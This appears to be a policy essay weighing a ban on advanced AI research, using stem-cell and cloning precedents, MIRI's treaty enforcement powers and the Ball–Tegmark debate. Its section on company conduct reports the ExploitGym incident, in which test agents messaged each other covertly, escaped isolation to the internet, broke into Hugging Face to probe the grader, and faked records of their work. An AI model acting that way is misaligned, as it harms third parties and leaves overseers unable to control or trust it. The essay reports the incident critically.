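The best measurements of what a restriction does to research come from biology. In 1998, researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into virtually any type of cell in the body. This required destroying embryos, which many people found unacceptable. In August 2001, President George W. Bush agreed to federal funding for research on these cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. There were 21 of these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. States, companies and charities could still pay for work on new lines.

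Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how Bush's policy affected American science. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report of June 2001, then counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998 and both were fashionable, but the policy didn't apply to RNA interference. If American work fell behind foreign work only on stem cells, the policy was probably the reason.

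American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below in 2002 and 2003. The gap was 29% from 2004 to 2007, and in 2007 alone it was too small to detect statistically. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35–40%, equivalent to losing between two and three years of work over seven years.

Rich universities recovered best. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average but almost fully recovered after 2003, while output elsewhere in the United States fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years and kept the privately funded work physically separate from federally funded work. Scientists also found partners in countries with looser rules. The number of papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists dropped in 2001 but showed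 no effect after that.

Some people think the policy did more good than harm. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that it increased funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to step in. California provided $3 billion over ten years from 2004. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California's output with that of a "synthetic" California, a statistical estimate of the state without the money, and finds that the real state produced 20% more stem-cell publications. But state funding can't explain why the recovery began. Furman and colleagues note that it was already under way in December 2005, when New Jersey became the first state to pay out grants.

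In the study, output fell sharply in 2001, although Bush didn't announce his policy until August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists were reacting to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put pending grant proposals on hold. If they're right, the chill reduced research before anyone knew what the rule would be. But the early decline could also mean that something else was going wrong in American stem-cell research, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

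The other detail comes from a check that used a different comparison group, research on adult and animal stem cells. Bush's policy didn't restrict funding for this work, yet American embryonic research did significantly worse than this work only in 2002 and 2003. Perhaps the controversy had a chilling effect on legal research in related areas. Or perhaps American stem-cell science was losing ground for unrelated reasons, in which case the main estimate of the policy's effect is too large. Furman and colleagues don't rely on this comparison, because scientists could easily move between the two kinds of research.

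Most of the differences between an AI ban and Bush's stem-cell policy make these figures too optimistic. The American recovery depended on private donors and foreign collaborators, and a treaty on AI research would outlaw private funding and foreign collaboration on banned topics. Scher and colleagues wrote their clause to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. For research that a treaty forbids, the fall in 2002 and 2003 is therefore a better guide than the recovery, and the loss would be greater still because Bush did not forbid any research. AI researchers would also have to interpret a phrase about superintelligent performance to know whether their work was allowed, whereas stem-cell biologists could check a list to see whether their cells qualified.

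The stem-cell case is more encouraging for AI research that stays legal. Funders could return once they learned what the rules allowed, as they did in biology, although smaller universities might wait longest. The figures also cover only American papers, and scientists in other countries may have made some of the discoveries missing from them.

### Cloning bans and the gain-of-function pause

Bans on human cloning must also separate a forbidden goal from useful work that shares its methods. To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, grow an embryo and place it in a womb. Researchers in therapeutic cloning use the same first step, called nuclear transfer, but take stem cells from the embryo instead. They hope to grow tissue that a patient's body won't reject.

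How much medical research a cloning ban prevents depends on which step it forbids. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman, but let licensed laboratories create such embryos for research. According to Furman and colleagues, in the years after 2001 Germany, Austria, Ireland and Italy prohibited nuclear transfer itself, which ruled out therapeutic cloning. The last three also barred work on existing embryonic stem cells.

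Nobody can estimate the size of the loss from these laws. Furman and colleagues considered estimating the effects of individual countries' policies but decided that the data wouldn't support it. Places that ban a science also tend to have little of it. Louisiana, for example, outlawed the destruction of embryos for any purpose, while states with strong biology departments mostly welcomed the research. If the United States and China led a ban on AI research, it would instead fall hardest on the two countries that do the most.

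Britain's solution doesn't transfer well to AI. A cloned embryo can't become a person unless somebody implants it, which is a separate and visible act, so lawmakers can allow the laboratory research and forbid only implantation. With AI, the last step towards a dangerous system might be a few more weeks of the same training run. That is why MIRI wants to restrict the earlier steps, and why its ban would prevent more research than a British-style cloning ban.

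The American pause on gain-of-function research shows how narrow a restriction can be. In this research, scientists change a virus to see, for example, whether it could spread more easily. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), officials first identified 18 projects that might be affected. They decided unclear cases one by one, and the head of an agency could exempt urgent work. Computer modelling and routine surveillance of influenza could generally continue.

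Those 18 projects are only the ones officials questioned at the start, so the count is a poor measure of the research the country lost. Some of them may have gone ahead, and the count can't include proposals that scientists decided not to write. HHS also expected the review to take 12 months, but NIH didn't lift the pause until 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began (NIH, 2017).

Even this carefully worded rule could cause confusion. It applied to experiments that scientists could "reasonably" expect to produce a more dangerous virus. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described it as applying to projects whose "intent" was to do so. The rule's own wording would have covered a virologist who wanted to test a vaccine and knew that the virus might become more transmissible along the way, but the Research Service's description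 would not have.

The pause is a good model for a ban on a few well-defined AI experiments, such as training an AI to copy itself to other computers, but a poor one for MIRI's research restrictions. The pause covered only government-funded research on three kinds of virus. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, and officials could hardly discuss each person's experiments as they did those 18 projects.

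### Predictions about SB 1047

The debate over California's SB 1047 produced many claims about lost research but no data. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It would have required developers to have safety plans and the ability to shut a model down if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would cripple academic research. She expected programmers to hesitate to build on open models that might later be shut down. Supporters replied that no university was training models on that scale.

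Because of the veto, nobody found out who was right. A skeptic shouldn't count these warnings as evidence of how much harm a ban would do, but the veto doesn't show that they were exaggerated either. They are most useful for explaining how a law could harm people it doesn't regulate, since academics who never train a large model still depend on companies to release them.

### Would specialised AI stay legal?

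Advocates reply that most useful research would continue because a ban would leave specialised AI alone. In their proposed text, Scher and colleagues call research on particular applications "permitted and encouraged", and they mention drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis. By Aguirre's figures, DeepMind trained AlphaFold with so little computing that a successor could use nearly fifty times as much before the run needed approval. Dean Ball's worry that existing research could not proceed under a ban looks exaggerated for work like this.

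The reply is less convincing for systems that use a general model to do a specialised job. For example, a hospital might use gpt-oss-120B, an open model already over MIRI's cap, to summarise patients' notes and warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Under MIRI's rules, the hospital could keep running the model, connect it to a current database of medicines and, within a limit, train it further on medical notes. The ban might affect the hospital very little for the first few years.

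Suppose its engineers find a way to stop the model from inventing symptoms. A method that works only on medical notes counts as research on an application, but one that makes the model more reliable at everything may count as an improvement to general-purpose AI, which the agency could restrict. The engineers may not know which kind they have until they test it on other tasks, and a cautious hospital would tell them not to run those tests. A better method is more likely to be useful elsewhere, and so more likely to cause them legal trouble.

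The hospital also can't train a good general model itself. It depends on companies that pay for one by selling it to millions of customers with different needs. If those companies are no longer allowed to build new ones, the hospital will eventually have to rely on an ageing model or a smaller specialised one. The smaller model might be good enough, especially if it only has to spot drug combinations, but it would probably be worse at understanding a doctor's hurried, misspelled note about something unusual, because that takes broad knowledge of language and the world.

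The transformer shows how hard it would be to separate the two kinds of research in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it in 2017 as a method of machine translation, which looks like a specialised application. Officials who allowed the paper for that reason would have missed the breakthrough that MIRI gives as its reason for restricting research. Banning it would have suppressed a technique that DeepMind's researchers later adapted for AlphaFold 2, a specialised system of the kind advocates promise to protect. Officials reading the paper in 2017 would have had little chance of foreseeing either result.

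## Judge how much power enforcement would give to states

Officials who can't tell dangerous research from harmless research have to watch both, and they need legal powers to do it. Those powers may prevent a disaster if AGI is possible. If it isn't, governments will still hold them, so a skeptic has to consider how else governments might use them.

MIRI's draft treaty, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, has the most detailed list of such powers. The drafters say they aren't policymakers and mean the draft as an illustration, so a real treaty would differ. But they tried to include everything they think a working ban requires, which makes the draft a fair guide to strict enforcement.

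### From chip registers to military force

Enforcement would start with finding the chips. Countries would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility and send a new international agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified that it was destroyed. The agency would also monitor chip factories, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Because some owners won't come forward, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for hidden chips, using supply-chain records, whistleblowers and data on electricity use.

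Inspectors would then watch the declared data centres continuously. They might install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and heat, add monitoring devices to the chips, and rerun a job at the agency's own facility to check that the operator had described it truthfully. The agency could also slow the chips or restrict the connections between them, to make a forbidden training run easier to distinguish from ordinary use. If inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

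Developers of medium-sized models would have to give the agency supervised access to their code and all their training data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during and after training. If it saw "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, it could pause that training run or every run of the same kind.

Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with people working close to the restricted subjects and to punish anyone who did restricted research. International inspectors might monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do such research or now work in a neighbouring field. A footnote suggests that countries may wish to consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

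If the agency received credible information about a secret project, a majority of its 15-member Executive Council could order what the draft calls a challenge inspection. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could keep the site under surveillance and inspect anyone who left.

The last step is action against a country that refuses to comply. Other members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if time was short, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military means. It could act on credible evidence that a country was about to pursue superintelligence, even if that country had never joined the treaty or had withdrawn from it.

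The draft does restrict this power. Force must be a last resort and proportionate to the threat, attackers must limit harm to civilians where practical, and nobody may use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop attacking. But it doesn't need the Council's approval before it attacks, and the other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions that meet these conditions.

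Yudkowsky and Soares defend the use of force in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement. They call it "not ideal" but say it may be necessary, and they accept that it could lead to war if the other country escalates. Their precedent is the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. They also think a government that understood the danger would have no reason to build superintelligence, so the holdouts would be countries whose leaders don't understand it.

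A government that considers superintelligence impossible would be that kind of holdout. It would see no danger in a large training run and might have good economic reasons to start one. Under the draft, any unauthorised run above the limit is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so the government couldn't avoid enforcement by denying that aim. The people most exposed to force would therefore be those whose leaders agree with the skeptic.

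If the skeptic is right, the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer precedent than the strike on Iran. The United States and its allies justified that war by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. An AI treaty could also lead to war over a threat that didn't exist, even if intelligence agencies located every chip correctly, because the chips couldn't produce AGI.

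Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a war over the ban is. Suppose, for illustration, that the treaty adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of war each year, or about 3% over 30 years. Someone who gives AGI less than a 1% chance would then consider such a war more likely than AGI.

### The argument over a global body

The dispute about state power became public as soon as FLI released its Statement in October 2025. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* summarises Dean Ball's objection. The Statement would lift the prohibition once scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe, and Ball asked how anyone could show that without building it first. Someone would need permission to build it, and he thought that would be a sanctioned institution run by a group of governments. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence",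 because governments that already have armies, police and "a monopoly on legitimate violence" would also control the most powerful technology ever conceived.

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection. According to Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange, the two men allowed for only two options: build superintelligence as soon as someone can, or accept a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power".

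The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can state what they value before they have a plan. A statement lets everyone see how many others share the concern, and specific proposals can follow. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball answered that he objected to the wording. He saw some sense in a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said never to build superintelligence. He worried about the condition "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the Statement. Kokotajlo assumed that its drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

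Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in one body. He argued that developers can prove safety before they build, and that other designs for a ban would offer more safety with less centralisation. Mowshowitz supports the Statement but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

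Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball responded that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work to a sweeping ban.

They resumed the argument in their debate that November. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark says the Statement was deliberately vague. This time his example is the law against child pornography, where a broad consensus created the political will for experts to work out the definitions. Ball describes a ban that would allow the next major model but forbid the one after it. After that, only a sanctioned group could do the research, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

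Ball says his nightmare is tyranny rather than losing a race to China. He imagines a small group controlling a tool of violence, a middle class living off its legal privileges, and a large underclass with little say over their own lives. He thinks licensing could make this substantially more likely.

Tegmark is right that a principle can come before the details, but the burden on a skeptic would depend on those details. If she signs a general statement, she helps create political will and lets other people decide how to use it. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also require much wider powers than enforcing a ban on child labour, because a factory inspector can see a child at a machine, but nobody can see a superintelligence by looking into a data centre. Inspectors would have to look at chips, code and researchers instead.

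A ban need not create the cartel Ball fears, though. It needs no approved builder if nobody is allowed to build AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that their treaties would bind governments as well as companies. But Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, list the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, which could lead to something close to that cartel. If superintelligence is impossible, such a project could never build it, but while the restrictions lasted it might be the only organisation in the world allowed to train the largest ordinary models, which would still be a valuable privilege.

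Skeptics who quote Ball disagree with him about whether AGI is possible. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, so he fears a monopoly over something he expects to exist. He also now works for OpenAI, which has a lot to lose from a ban. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) describes him as the company's head of strategic futures.

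His recent position is less hostile to enforcement than the 2025 exchange suggests. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him among the OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to advance beyond human control. They didn't ask for a ban, and a government could build the tools without using them. But tools that can slow AI development across several countries probably include some of the monitoring that a ban would need.

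### Would surveillance have to keep growing?

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two AI researchers who oppose a long pause, also fear that enforcing one would give governments too much power. Training an AI gets cheaper over time, so to keep the same level of protection, a regulator has to watch smaller and smaller computers. Barnett has argued that the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might gain only a decade. Better algorithms often come from small groups sharing ideas online, and stopping that progress would mean policing what people usually consider free speech. He concluded that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

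The arithmetic supports them if progress continues. A single H100, which costs roughly $30,000, would need about 32 years at full capacity to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then in five years the same chip could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks. Inspectors would then have to care about individual chips in offices and university departments.

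MIRI accepts much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development, if people keep improving chips and algorithms. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose restricting the research early, so that laptops never become powerful enough for such development. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a ban would be no more invasive for the average person than controls on nuclear weapons technology.

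That may be true for the average person, but the plan moves much of the surveillance onto researchers. It also depends on the research restrictions working everywhere for as long as the ban lasts. If a better algorithm leaked, governments would have to let the ban weaken or extend it to smaller computers. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* makes the extension fairly easy. When delay would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general could lower the minimum size of cluster that countries must declare, with immediate effect for 30 days. The Executive Council could then make the change permanent without countries having to ratify a new text.

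Supporters of a ban reply that governments have restricted many technologies without becoming tyrannies. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning. According to PauseAI, 60 countries now fully or partly ban human cloning, and there is no verified case of a cloned person. American regulation of nuclear power is another example. New reactors became so expensive that companies almost stopped ordering them in the late 1970s, and ordinary life changed little.

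PauseAI also points out that AI depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, only TSMC in Taiwan can manufacture those chips, and PauseAI says Nvidia alone designs the most advanced ones for AI. Governments can control much of the supply by watching a handful of companies, without searching anyone's home.

This record is good evidence that a few decades of banning something that needs rare equipment doesn't turn a country into a police state. It is weaker evidence about a long ban on something that keeps getting cheaper. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which left few people with a reason to cheat, and a student still can't enrich uranium at home.

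Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work. Countries banned them without intrusive policing, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing them. The world survived that failure. MIRI's draft says that a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so MIRI can't accept as much cheating. The biological weapons ban shows that mild enforcement is possible, but not that it would prevent enough cheating to meet MIRI's standard.

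A skeptic needn't hold a ban to that standard. She thinks a violation would probably be harmless, so she can reasonably prefer mild enforcement and accept that some people will get away with cheating.

### Why the same powers cost a skeptic more

People who expect AGI can regard these powers as necessary for survival. Even Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He opposes a police state because he finds the evidence for a catastrophe too weak.

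Scher and colleagues go further and argue that a ban would reduce the risk of tyranny. They admit that governments could misuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they expect that without a ban, a private company would build superintelligence, possibly together with a government. If the company managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power, which makes a few new inspection powers look minor by comparison.

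The argument that a ban would prevent a greater tyranny doesn't work for someone who is sure that AGI is impossible, because nobody could seize power with superintelligence that nobody can build. If the ban's own threat to freedom is one-tenth as bad as the threat from a company with superintelligence, and the ban would remove the company's threat completely, then the ban, judged only by its effect on freedom, is worthwhile for anyone who gives superintelligence more than a 10% chance. A skeptic who gives it a 0.1% chance would see the ban's threat to freedom as a hundred times larger than the one it removes.

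She also has to consider what an agency would do in the decades after it failed to find a superintelligence. It could take the lack of one as proof that the ban was working. Its staff would still have their registers, cameras and legal powers, and other people would want to use them for other purposes. A country's rivals could learn from the chip register where its computing power was. Training data can include medical records or private messages. A government that disliked researchers' politics would want a list of their whereabouts, and an official might call a model "worrisome" because it answered questions about a massacre that the official's government denies. The draft protects secrets and doesn't authorise any of these uses, but officials could still misuse the information once they had it.

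Powers can also legally spread to new purposes. In Shapira's transcript, Ball imagines a law that has the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but he wouldn't worry much about the results because he expects the justices to approve nearly every model. He worries more about a panel with union representatives and other interested groups, which might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark accepts that this could happen and says he would be happy to start with a single light safety requirement.

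Some skeptics would be glad if the agency started protecting jobs, or if inspectors used their access to data centres to find illegal surveillance of workers. But they can't count on either, because the people who run the agency in ten years will decide how its powers develop, and they may have very different concerns.

A ban would also give states less new power than a full list of enforcement powers suggests, because governments already have many of them. A skeptic should count only the powers that the ban would add. Yudkowsky and Soares call restricting one research programme "a drop in the bucket" compared with everything else that states regulate. Scher and colleagues point to existing American surveillance, export controls, inspections of nuclear sites and limits on publishing nuclear research.

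Governments can intervene in AI even without a ban. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, with no specific power to block it and no fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked worsening an already difficult relationship with the government. Ball criticised the arrangement as informal, improvised licensing. A clear statute might restrain officials more, but MIRI's draft would go far beyond current practice by creating an international agency with its own inspectors and permitting force against countries that never agreed to the treaty.

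### Which limits would help?

Scher and colleagues think safeguards could prevent domestic misuse, and suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined authority and transparency. These aims are sensible, but how well they protect people depends on the details, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has gaps.

An expiry date would stop powers from continuing out of habit. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and its main time limit is the 30 days for emergency changes. Even that is a weak check, because if the Council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of the members voting can approve it. Ten of the 15 members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The Council could use the same procedure to loosen the rules, but an agency whose job is to prevent human extinction will probably find it easier to tighten them.

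A skeptic should also ask whether officials would have to delete the information they had collected when a power expires. Unless the law required it, they would still have years of files on chips, code and people. The law could also make them remove cameras and other monitoring equipment, but devices inside the chips would be harder to take out. An expiry date also could not undo deaths from an attack that took place before the power expired.

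Courts would help most with domestic enforcement. A judge could require a warrant for a search, order officials to return seized equipment or overturn a researcher's punishment. The draft doesn't rule this out, since it leaves penalties to national law, but it creates no international court. The Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, settle disputes and review military action afterward. Five of its seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so some of the countries best able to launch a strike would help judge whether it was justified.

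Judges also have to apply the law as written, including any presumption about what a large training run is for. A skeptic should insist that defendants be allowed to rebut that presumption, because otherwise even a fair trial could end in an absurd conviction.

The draft's inspection rules are its best protection against abuse. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The country has a say in choosing them, and they may share only information relevant to the treaty. The agency must also keep declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. But a majority of the Council can raise the limit of 20, and the limit doesn't apply to the continuous monitoring of declared data centres.

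Better technology might make that monitoring less intrusive. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips would let people use the chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Ideally, a device would reveal whether a chip had been used to break the rules without revealing anything else about the owner's work. But these devices are at an early stage, and for now inspectors would need physical access. A skeptic could ask that inspections be scaled back automatically once reliable devices exist.

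These limits do little to reduce the risk of war, because a country that thinks it has hours to prevent human extinction won't wait for a court. The only reliable way to avoid that risk is to leave the right to use force out of the ban. A purely national ban wouldn't need that right, because ordinary regulators could enforce the ban, subject to warrants, appeals and an expiry date. Their powers would be much like those governments already use in other industries.

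This choice gives weaker protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. PauseAI is more hopeful and thinks a ban in the United States, or even just in California, could pause the most advanced work. If Scher and colleagues are closer to the truth, a national ban would protect people from AGI for long only if other countries passed their own bans within those six months.

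## Compare the ban with rules that do not depend on AGI being possible

A national ban with warrants, appeals and an expiry date might burden skeptics little enough for them to accept it. That would show only that the ban is better than doing nothing, and governments have other options. Similarly, a householder offered fairly priced fire insurance should still ask whether rewiring the house would be a better use of the money.

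A good alternative raises the probability of AGI at which a ban becomes worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a ban costs a thousandth of what AGI would destroy and prevents half of the destruction, so it breaks even at 1 in 500. Suppose also that another rule would prevent 30% of the destruction and reduce the harms AI already causes by enough to justify its own cost. Adding the ban would then prevent only another 20%, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of AGI is above 1 in 200. A skeptic who puts it at 1 in 300 should prefer the other rule alone. Stop advocates would dispute the 30%. If the other rule prevents none of the destruction, the ban still breaks even at 1 in 500, and the skeptic could support both.

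Skeptics and campaigners have proposed four main alternatives.

| Option | If AGI is impossible | If AGI is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how companies test and run AI | Fewer break-ins and other accidents | Fewer accidents along the way, but companies may still build AGI |
| Safety standards that developers must show they meet | Safer products, but more paperwork and delay | Could block AGI if the standards apply before training |
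| Resilience and rules on use | Better defences against crime and ordinary attacks | Less damage from weaker systems, but perhaps little help against a superintelligence |
| Dropping AGI as a research goal | More effort on specific problems | Fewer people aiming at AGI, but companies can ignore the advice |

### Rules on the companies' conduct

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, doubts superintelligence but still wants governments to intervene. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government to Force Them to Slow* (2026). Newport replied, apparently the next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing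 It Can Still Cause Harm*.

He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. But people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks the companies are too committed to their beliefs to reform themselves.

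His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, must break into a piece of software and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than on its public products to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software and used flaws in that server to reach the internet.

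About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. They already knew how to generate the flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

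Newport calls this negligent and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. The record mostly supports him. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how important the team's observations were. Their staff rebuilt the server and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

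His account of the motive is less certain. He thinks OpenAI was desperate to do well on a test it considered a milestone towards superintelligence, but OpenAI says it was working out which safeguards its models would need.

A law on testing wouldn't have to settle that. It could require companies to isolate dangerous tests properly, stop a test if an agent gets out, and warn the victims promptly. It could also impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Aguirre proposes this for AGI, but a legislature could apply it to any AI agent that breaks into someone's computers. These rules would be useful even if AGI is impossible, and most of the cost would fall on the few companies that run such tests.

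Newport adds that restraining OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't hold back AI in general, because the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars have little to do with language models. But he doesn't name a law, and "slowing down" the companies could mean anything from safety inspections to a cap on training.

Stop advocates can reply that a company might follow every laboratory rule and still build something nobody can control. Hubinger says that Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making it do what people intend. More careful testing wouldn't supply that plan. It may not even contain today's kind of agent for long. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

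Rules for a few companies may also fail to cover whoever builds AGI. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A reader commenting on another of Newport's posts, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, points out that if language models can't reach superintelligence, researchers will look for a method that can. This is a good reply to Newport in particular, because he doesn't claim superintelligence is impossible.

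### Making developers show that a system is safe

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball's debate covered the idea of an "FDA for AI", named after the American drug regulator. The safety standards Tegmark proposes would put the burden of proof on developers, so a company couldn't sell its product if the evidence that it was safe was unclear.

A skeptic can support this without believing in AGI, because experts can test whether an existing chatbot gives a terrorist useful instructions for making a bioweapon. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in June 2026. His company had backed laws that mainly require transparency, including California's SB 53, but he now wants binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. He may well be sincere, though large companies can afford to prepare safety evidence more easily than their smaller competitors can.

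Requiring developers to rule out more dangers will block more harmless systems. If each test wrongly fails one harmless system in 20 and the law requires ten independent tests, about 40% of harmless systems will fail at least one. A skeptic should therefore ask for a short list of specific dangers, each with a stated pass mark, and be wary of vague items such as "loss of human control". If AGI is impossible, every system deserves to pass that item, but a regulator who believes in AGI might never find the evidence good enough.

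She should also ask whether the standards apply to models used only inside a company. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a standard for products on sale would not have covered it. Drug regulators supervise trials as well as sales, and an AI regulator would need similar authority over internal tests.

For a stop advocate, whether standards differ from a ban depends on when the proof is due. If it is due before training, the requirement would stop any attempt at superintelligence, as a ban would. If it is due after training, the proof would come too late.

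Advocates can also question the proof, because a test is worth less if the system being tested can tamper with the results. The agents in OpenAI's test researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Ordinary AI has this problem too, and a skeptic could respond by asking for outside testers who keep their own records.

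Such testers would need more independence than METR had. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates they would investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says there was too much material for people to read, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that are often unreliable.

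### Resilience and rules on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would mostly regulate how people use AI and restrict its development less. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that experts are unlikely ever to agree about superintelligence, so governments should choose policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

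Narayanan and Kapoor think policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI fail this test. They call such policies nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. These limits might help to contain a superintelligence, but if none is coming, they leave a few companies in control of the market. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that used it. They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on AGI would restrict skeptics' freedom on the basis of such a belief.

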